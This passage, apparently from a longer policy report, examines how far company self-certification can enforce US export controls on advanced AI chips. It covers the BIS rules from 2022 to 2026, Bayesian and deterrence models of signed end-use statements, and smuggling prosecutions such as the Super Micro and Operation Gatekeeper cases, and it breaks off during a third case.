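# How reliable company self-certification is in enforcing controls on AI hardware

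## What companies certify when they sell AI chips abroad

US export controls require companies to get a government license before sending the most powerful AI chips, or machines that contain them, to certain countries and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. BIS can rarely see for itself where a chip ends up, so it relies heavily on self-certification, meaning a company's signed statement that a sale, a user or a use meets the export rules. Buyers state who will use the chips, where and for what, and sellers state that they have checked. BIS officials visit some foreign buyers to look for the goods, but much of the paperwork stays with the companies, which must keep it for five years.

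### Which chips and which buyers

BIS introduced the controls on October 7, 2022 and revised them a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that they cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Computers matter because most controlled chips are shipped inside AI servers, which hold several chips each. BIS says the aim is to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage." The agency's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that this kind of computing power can train AI models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

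The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 and newer Blackwell chips exceed the control threshold, as do AMD's MI325X and MI350X.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. The destinations of most concern are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia and Iran. Sales to two other country groups, which BIS uses for national-security and missile concerns, also need licenses. The ownership test applies to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the unit placing the order is elsewhere. Whether a delivery to a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur is lawful can therefore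 depend on who owns the buyer, which customs officers cannot determine by inspecting the shipment.

Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology also falls under US jurisdiction, much as if it had been made in the United States.

### One server and its paperwork

Suppose a data center in Malaysia orders an AI server in mid-2026. The paperwork begins well before the order, when the chip is made. The designer sends its design to a foundry, which makes the chip, and a packaging company then mounts the chip with its memory. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for the designer to be on a BIS list of approved designers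 or to hold a temporary "authorized" status.

The rule also introduced a know-your-customer vetting form. The designer supplies information about itself, the foundry relies on it, and BIS decides whom to approve. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, authorized status requires quarterly reports, and since April 13, 2026, it has lapsed 180 days after the designer applies for full approval. These requirements are close to a formality for an Nvidia chip, but they matter more when an unfamiliar design firm approaches a foundry and may be ordering for someone else.

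After a server maker builds the chips into a machine, whoever exports the machine must decide which export category it belongs to. BIS's *Part 748*, the chapter of the regulations on license applications, allows a company to ask for an official classification but does not require it to. Usually the exporter classifies the machine itself and declares the classification in an electronic export filing, which freight forwarders and customs officers then rely on. Customs can detain and inspect a shipment, but if it does not, a false classification lets a controlled server travel as ordinary electronics.

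The most important document is the end-use statement, which the buyer, the Malaysian data center, signs. It names the end user (the party that will actually use the goods), the place and the purpose. The distributor relies on the statement and passes it to the server maker, which also relies on it. Compliance staff at either company may check it against public records or send someone to inspect the site, but how thoroughly they check is largely up to them.

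In mid-2026, this statement could also determine whether BIS heard about the sale in advance. Exports to Malaysia did not need a license in practice. A worldwide requirement from January 2025 was formally in place, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce it. If the statement named a locally owned end user with an ordinary commercial purpose, the exporter could ship without applying for a license.

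When a sale does need a license, the government reviews the paperwork before the sale goes ahead. The applicant must disclose the name and address of every party to the transaction. Part 748 makes the certifications by the applicant and the consignee (the party that receives the goods) part of the regulations, and it deems a license void if the applicant obtained it without disclosing the required facts. BIS and the other agencies that review the application can refuse it or ask for more information, but most of what they review is the parties' own account.

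The last party in the chain is the cloud customer, who rents the server's computing power over the internet. For a long time, the export rules largely didn't cover such rentals. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in a third country. Data centers might ask about a customer's ownership, but mostly for their own reasons.

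The validated end-user program, which BIS opened to data centers in October 2024, is an alternative to certifying each sale. A data center in an eligible country that passes a single demanding review can receive chips under a general authorization, without a separate license for each order. *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the review as covering physical security and cybersecurity. BIS can withdraw the status, and it removed three Chinese facilities from the wider program at the end of 2025.

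### What a seller must know

A seller that ships in reliance on a buyer's false statement does not always break the law, because many of the rules on end users and end uses apply only if the seller had "knowledge" of the problem. Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability," according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. The regulations treat "reason to know" as a variant of the same standard.

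Under long-standing BIS guidance, a seller may generally rely on a customer's end-use statement without verifying it if nothing about the order looks wrong, unless a specific regulation says otherwise. If there are red flags, meaning signs that the goods may be going somewhere they should not, the seller must inquire and resolve them before shipping. The seller may not tell its sales staff to avoid asking questions.

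In May 2025 BIS published guidance on red flags for AI chips in particular, aimed at diversion (the movement of goods to a user, place or use other than the one declared). Companion documents from the same month warned about AI model training for certain countries and about dealings in certain Chinese-linked chips. Drawing on the guidance and on later cases, Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists these warning signs, among others:

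- a buyer with no history in the business, or none of the equipment needed to run AI chips
- a buyer who cannot explain what the chips are for, or who else will have access to them
- payments from a company that appears nowhere on the shipping documents
- routes through common transshipment hubs, the third countries through which shippers send goods on to their real destination
- requests to relabel or repackage the goods
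- a data center without the electricity, cooling or floor space for the servers it has ordered

The last sign is unusually helpful to an honest seller because someone can check it by visiting a building. The others mostly require the seller to judge documents supplied by the customer.

The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends obtaining self-certifications as a baseline, but warns that recent enforcement has shown they do not outweigh evidence that they are probably false. Collecting another signed certification therefore does not resolve existing red flags.

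The case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, shows how BIS applies the standard. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer Central South CAD Center was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. BIS usually refuses these licenses. BIS also objected to exports Cadence made to an associated company after its legal team had found the connection and worked to drop the customer. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations of the export regulations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

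A false statement is an offense in its own right, whether the signer makes it to BIS directly or through another company in the chain. Statements remain in effect after they are signed, so a signer who learns that a material fact has changed must disclose the change. Each willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. In civil cases, BIS can impose a penalty of twice the value of the transaction, as it did in February 2026, when the equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

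These are serious threats to an American manufacturer. They are probably less serious to a small foreign buyer with no assets in the United States, because BIS can put the buyer on the Entity List but often cannot bring it to court.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial," which in practice meant it refused them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for one class of chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples. The policy covers only direct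 exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. An application to send the same chip to China from Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, and so does one from the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

In exchange for a case-by-case hearing, the exporter must supply certifications and supporting information on several points:

- US supply: the exports will not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, and will not take foundry capacity away from chips of similar or higher grade for American users.
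- Volume: the processing performance shipped to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for the same product. Across the two markets, that allows China at most one chip in three.
- End use: the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, no prohibited party is involved in the deal, and no such party will get remote access.
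- Cloud customers: the exporter passes on the buyer's description of its know-your-customer checks, the steps it takes to establish who its customers are. It also lists any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.
- Physical security: the exporter describes how the receiving site protects the chips.

If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must also verify, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary," that the service will keep prohibited parties out. It must also verify that nobody will give a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an end user not disclosed in the license without BIS's agreement.

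Only one condition requires outside confirmation. Before every shipment, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States and certify that their performance is no higher than stated in the application. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and be free of control from China or any other D:5 country. It cannot hold a stake in any party to the deal or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. It can test a sample rather than every chip, but it must choose the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, which suspends the exporter's access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another lab.

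Laboratory testing provides independent evidence that a shipment contains H200s and not faster chips, but it can't show whether the Chinese buyer will rent them to a military institute. The American exporter vouches for how the chips will be used based mainly on what the buyer tells it, and the buyer has a strong incentive to give the answers that secure the license.

BIS says it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule does not specify how often, or which elements are relevant. According to the rule, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, on a form that the agency estimates takes 29.7 minutes to complete.

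### The rules as of December 2026

The rules changed again in 2026, partly to clear up confusion over the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into three tiers for chip exports. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but did not repeal it, which created doubt about whether the overseas units of Chinese companies still needed licenses. BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that they did, wherever they were located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licenses for about 18 months, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The guidance did not require legitimate data centers to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for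 Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

A larger change took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there is too high. The server for the Malaysian data center in the earlier example would now need a license unless the data center or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, in which case the exporter would have to report the sale.

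The November rule also requires exporters to get a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to cloud customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that figure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers. Data centers that were already selling this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people online, are exempt.

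The important change for self-certification is that data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters must now perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. Sellers can no longer simply believe a customer until something looks wrong. Because of the license requirement for the five countries, BIS also receives end-use statements before the chips ship. But the exemptions give companies new claims to certify: that a parent company is American, that a workload is only a recommender system, or that Chinese customers together use less than the threshold.

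Several older rules continue alongside this one. The January 2026 policy still governs direct sales of H200-class chips to China. The 2025 due-diligence rule for foundries also remains, but designers in certain countries now have fewer ways to overcome its presumption. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS suspended it after less than two months. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless the agency extended it. The November 2026 rule may change, since BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-center deals "contestable."

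### Three ways a certificate can be wrong

Buyers sometimes lie in end-use statements. A data center, for example, might sign one for servers that it intends to send on to China. If the buyer is a well-prepared front company, the seller can ask sensible questions, receive consistent answers and still file a false certificate in good faith. Asking the same buyer for more signatures will not help much, because the seller needs information that the buyer does not control.

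Some sellers are careless and don't follow up on warning signs. A seller may file the buyer's end-use statement and ship the chips even though the buyer is a month-old company with no data center and is paying from Hong Kong. Fines and due-diligence duties are most likely to work against this kind of failure, because BIS can usually find and punish the company at fault.

A salesperson at the server maker or a manager at the distributor may also collude with the buyer, knowing where the machines are really going and helping to produce convincing answers. The company's lawyers may still believe the certificate they approve. This is harder to catch than an ordinary lie by a customer, because the person who is supposed to question the buyer is working with them and can warn them when an inspection is coming.

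## Theory: when a signed statement carries information

A signed end-use statement helps a seller judge whether a buyer will divert the chips only if honest buyers are more likely to sign than dishonest ones. Signing is easy for a buyer who plans to send servers on to China, and refusing would end the sale. If every buyer signs, the seller can't use the signature to tell which buyers are honest.

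### What a signature does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes the point exact:

odds of diversion after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the buyer is a diverter, divided by the probability of seeing it if the buyer is honest. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 orders will be diverted, so the odds of diversion are 1 to 9. If diverters and honest buyers always sign, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Even if one diverter in ten refused to sign and every honest buyer still signed, the chance of diversion among signed orders would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

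Now suppose an inspector later visits every buyer. A strong inspection catches 90% of diverters and a weak one catches 20%. Each also wrongly fails 5% of honest buyers, perhaps because their records are disorganized.

| What the seller knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer signed | 1 | 10% |
| Buyer signed and passed the weak check | 0.84 | 8.6% |
| Buyer signed and passed the strong check | 0.11 | 1.2% |
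| Buyer signed and failed the weak check | 4 | 31% |
| Buyer signed and failed the strong check | 18 | 67% |

Passing the weak check adds little reassurance beyond the signature. Failing the strong check is serious evidence against a buyer but not proof, because a third of the buyers who fail it are honest.

The statement is still useful here because it gives the inspector something to compare with what is in the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of the documents alone as low in effectiveness. They expect such checks to work mainly against violators of low to moderate sophistication, because companies can forge paperwork or hide behind obscure ownership structures.

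### When lying pays

A signature would carry more information if the penalty for lying kept dishonest buyers from signing. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) surveys the usual economic model of deterrence, which assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose.

Suppose a diverted sale worth V brings an extra profit of mV, where m is the premium over an ordinary sale. The violator pays a fine of 2V with probability p, so the expected fine is 2pV. Cheating is unprofitable only if 2pV exceeds mV, so p must exceed m/2. With a premium of 30% (m = 0.3), the chance of paying the fine must be above 15%. If diverted chips sell for twice the normal price (m = 1), it must be above 50%.

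The 2V in this calculation is the legal maximum for civil cases. The *Penalties* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the limit as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The flat amount is larger only for transactions under about $187,000, which is less than the price of one top-end AI server. David Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, cited the same limits to a House subcommittee in February 2026 and said they were too low to deter violators. He was also asking for more money and tougher penalties, but his claim is reasonable if m is near 1.

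The formula may overstate deterrence because it assumes that BIS always imposes the maximum fine, as it did on Applied Materials. If the typical fine were V, the thresholds would double to 30% and 100%. The formula also requires p to be the chance that someone notices the diversion, BIS proves it and the violator pays. The law firm Torres Trade Law reports that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a few large settlements could produce that increase without much change in p.

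Congress could lower the threshold by raising the fine. A House bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. Cheating would then be unprofitable once p exceeded m/4, which is 7.5% and 25% in the two examples. A committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to the tracking site wtfvote.us. In September, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, still described legislation to raise fines as pending.

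Prison and the loss of export privileges can matter more than the fine. If the violator values these other losses at L, then p must exceed mV/(2V + L). For a $10 million sale with m = 1, the threshold drops from 50% to 10% if the manufacturer would lose $80 million in future profits by being barred from exporting. BIS can deny export privileges for up to 10 years after certain criminal convictions, and other businesses break the law if they take part in an export transaction with a denied company. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order of up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

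The threat of prison can deter a person who can't afford a fine, or whose employer would pay it. But prosecutors have to show that the person acted willfully, and if the person is abroad, another government has to agree to extradite them.

### The case for self-certification

A certificate can be worth requiring even if it doesn't separate honest buyers from dishonest ones. It costs the government little because companies do most of the work. BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Peters, to police exports of all dual-use goods. BIS can require a signature on every sale, including those it has no official to check.

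The signature also creates liability. A false statement is itself an offense, so prosecutors may be able to charge a buyer who lied about owning a data center even if they never find the servers. That gives a company with assets and a reputation to protect a good reason to investigate a customer before vouching for it.

Certificates are also part of a paper trail. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor or official could pick a random sample of chips and follow them through the documents. The end-use statement, license, purchase order, customs filing, carrier's tracking data and receiving warehouse's logs should all agree. A liar can easily make one document look right, but will find it harder to make all six agree when other companies, some with no stake in the fraud, produced several of them.

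Finally, certification makes it harder for a seller to plead ignorance. Avellar and Grunewald note that the "knowledge" standard also protects Nvidia and the server makers when a reseller diverts their chips. But when a file names the end user and the site, the seller has those facts, and has a red flag to resolve if the site turns out to be a small office.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a verification method can be valuable even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more costly. Self-certification meets this modest standard because a smuggler has to invent a company, an address and a plausible business. This probably deters some amateurs. Whether it deters anyone else depends on how the cost of the disguise compares with the profit from smuggling.

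### Confessions and denials

Much of the economic research on self-reporting concerns a different kind of statement, in which violators report their own offenses. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds such reports to a model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. In the model, offenders who come forward pay about as much as they would pay on average if they stayed silent.

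For example, suppose the fine is 2V and the chance of paying it is 20%. A violator who stays silent expects to pay 0.4V. If the authorities offer to settle for slightly less than 0.4V, the violator does better by confessing, while anyone considering the offense faces almost the same expected penalty as before. Kaplow and Shavell note that the government saves the cost of detecting people who report themselves. Those people also benefit because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

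The scheme assumes that the authorities can catch people who stay silent. If they never could, the expected fine for silence would be zero, and no violator would confess if it meant paying a fine. Self-reporting therefore can't replace investigators, though it lets a given number of them oversee more people.

BIS has its own version, called voluntary self-disclosure, and issued memoranda in 2022, 2023 and 2024 encouraging companies to use it, according to its September 2024 rule. The right discount on fines is hard to set. If disclosure cut a fine of 2V in half, a company that cared only about money would disclose only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 50%. But if a much larger discount reduced the fine to 0.1V, a company could divert chips at a 30% premium, disclose the violation and still profit.

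Innocent companies rarely confess to export violations, so a confession is very strong evidence of guilt. An end-use statement is more like a denial, which guilty and innocent companies both make. Kaplow and Shavell's results therefore support BIS's disclosure program much more than they support its reliance on certificates.

Disclosure also works poorly when the company's managers don't know about the offense, as when a salesperson is colluding with the buyer. The economists Angelucci and Han study whether authorities should reduce penalties when employees report misconduct. They note that leniency programs for companies often also shield the employees involved, while programs for employees are rare. An employee who can earn leniency by reporting first is a threat to everyone else in the scheme. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further and pay whistleblowers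 who report export violations, which would raise p without relying on the company's honesty.

### Why AI chips are a hard case

The deterrence condition is easiest to meet when the premium is small, the violator can pay and the seller wants to know the truth. In the market for AI chips, often none of these is true.

Resale premiums are high and seem to have risen. In 2025 an industry executive put the markup on banned chips at 30–50% in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. In July of that year, the Financial Times found a premium of about 50% on racks of Nvidia's B200 chips, in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. By April 2026 the newer B300 servers cost about $1 million each in China, according to Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) of Reuters. The Next Web (2026) gives the American list price as about $550,000, which makes m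 about 0.8 and the threshold about 41%. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives prices of $1.1 million in China and $400,000 in America, which makes m 1.75 and the threshold nearly 90%.

Most of the gap between the last two estimates comes from the American price. Both overstate the smugglers' profit because they leave out the costs of shipping, brokers and front companies, though the premium easily covers these. A New York marketing executive allegedly told a business partner in 2024 that moving Nvidia chips to China could bring in millions in profit per order, according to court records reported by Fortune (2026).

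Enforcement can also push the premium up, so a crackdown that makes smuggling riskier can make each successful shipment more profitable. Reuters' sources attributed the 2026 price rise partly to a smuggling crackdown that had cut supply. The Next Web puts the late 2025 price at about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000), barely above its figure for the list price. On these figures, the required chance of punishment rose from about 2% to 41% within months, although the starting point depends heavily on which American price is used.

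Shell companies are a problem because a fine deters only a company that will be around to pay it. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 servers for $120 million. A broker had the company set up a shell in Malaysia to hide the connection. The maximum civil fine for the order would be $240 million, but a shell with no assets could pay none of it. If m = 1 and BIS can collect less than half of the maximum fine, cheating is profitable even when detection is certain. Putting the shell on the Entity List doesn't help much, since its owners can register another. The people behind it may still fear prison, but only if prosecutors can identify and reach them.

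Sellers do have assets, so the threat of a fine falls mostly on them. But they may profit from not asking questions. Suppose a distributor earns a 10% margin on an order worth V and risks a fine of 2V. There is a 20% chance that BIS discovers the diversion and, if it does, a 20% chance that it can prove the distributor knew. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.2 × 2V, or 0.08V, which is less than the margin of 0.1V. If the distributor investigates and finds that the buyer is lying, it must either give up the sale or ship anyway, with the investigation as evidence of what it knew.

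If BIS could prove knowledge half the time, the expected fine would be 0.2V and sellers would no longer profit from ignorance. The due-diligence duty of November 2026 could have a similar effect, because BIS can penalize a seller for failing to investigate without proving what the seller knew. That makes the seller's certificate more informative if BIS checks the seller's due diligence often enough for sellers to expect a visit.

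## Criminal cases: how false certificates were used to smuggle AI chips

Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several cases in which someone allegedly lied to a server maker about who would use its machines. Court papers describe what buyers told sellers, who relied on those statements and how sellers checked them. Most defendants have not stood trial, so much of this evidence is allegation.

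### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, a board member and the senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer."

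The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for delivery to outside brokers' customers in China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a license to send the servers there.

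Super Micro staff had to approve Company-1's orders before Super Micro would allocate the servers. Prosecutors say that Company-1's executives named their own company as the end user. They also say that the defendants, including two senior people at Super Micro, helped the executives prepare false records to support that claim to Super Micro's own staff.

Company-1's orders grew quickly. In the last quarter of Super Micro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 brought in about $99.7 million and ranked as Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Over 2024 and 2025, it bought about $2.5 billion of servers, which The Wire China (2026) calculates was one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned.

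The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the sales, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of goods went to China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025. That is about five times what Company-1 spent in the whole 2024 quarter.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as the purchases increased, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a detailed account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. According to passages of the indictment quoted by CRN, the defendants pressured some compliance staff to release shipments and used encrypted messaging apps to draft false answers to questions about Company-1's business.

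Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. A lack of space is one of the warning signs on BIS's list, but a dishonest buyer can forge a lease too, so a lease doesn't prove the space exists unless someone visits the site.

The defendants allegedly prepared for site visits by staging thousands of "dummy" servers, nonworking replicas of Super Micro's machines, where Company-1 claimed to be storing the real ones. When Super Micro did an audit in August 2025, some of the dummies were in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, and the real servers had already left for China.

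Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access to the sites. Prosecutors say Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers to one auditor who was elsewhere at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*).

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for the visit. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved the stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI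 servers* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the officer during the inspection.

An inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers with the sales records could approve a warehouse full of dummy machines. Switching on a random sample would probably have exposed the dummies, since they didn't work. Unannounced inspections would also have helped, because preparing so many dummies takes time.

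The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how investigators first learned of the scheme. Fortune (2026) quotes the view that the scheme was "pretty sophisticated" and that the compliance function apparently didn't detect it. If the indictment is accurate, that is a little unfair to the compliance staff, who noticed enough to stop shipments but seem to have lacked the power to keep holding them when a co-founder of the company wanted them released.

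Supermicro is not a defendant. On the day of the charges, the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the individuals had deceived the company. Its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the trade compliance program. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

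Under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to the three conspiracy charges from March and a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that someone diverted servers, but it doesn't prove what Liaw or Chang did.

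### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, smuggled AI chips apparently without help from anyone inside the seller. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. The Department of Justice made the case public that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, under the name Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million to fund the scheme was wired from China.

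Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from the court papers. Hsu made the first in October 2024, paying $10.8 million for 60 boards that each hold up to eight chips. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

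Hsu avoided most of the export paperwork by naming an American end user. Selling chips to a customer in the United States for use there isn't exporting, so the seller doesn't need an export license. Lenovo described the transaction as "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified "their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances." The court papers contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

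Hsu's second order was larger, at 300 boards with 2,400 chips for $55.6 million. This time he told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. In January 2025 a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo could see only Hsu's payment. A bank that saw both payments might have questioned why a Hong Kong logistics company was funding a Texan's order for a Thai customer.

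Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three, beginning with 32 boards. The false statement had passed the seller's checks, but BIS agents detained the boards when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta in February 2025.

After the detention, the smugglers moved the business to warehouses around New York City. According to prosecutors, Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a New York technology company, ran a group chat of 20 to 30 people where he told workers which warehouses to go to. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN." Investigators found five shipments relabeled this way. The smugglers then allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably for onward shipment to China. In two cases, the pallets came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than through Hsu.

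In early May 2025, agents received information about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and then quietly removed the goods. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. The group wanted to inspect the chips before paying. Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly organized the inspection team and agreed to instruct its members not to mention China. The ransom went to a government-controlled account. When the smugglers arrived with three trucks the next day, agents detained the goods.

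Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026. As of early 2026, Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is American, and to consider asking for end-use certificates in domestic sales. These steps would close a gap in the paperwork, but they wouldn't have stopped Hsu, who was willing to give Lenovo whatever assurances it asked for. Contacting the named end users directly might have been more effective, although a smuggler can also recruit someone to pose as the end user.

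Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect due diligence and still lose chips to smugglers through a server builder that didn't. He asked whether Lenovo should have done better. Lenovo replied that it has a rigorous compliance program and had cooperated fully with the authorities.

### The $170 million order that failed

In one case, the seller's doubts stopped the sale. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* describes an October 2023 order by Tommy Shad English, who ran an equipment company in Georgia. Claiming to act for a company in Thailand, he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going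 to China or any other country with heightened export requirements.

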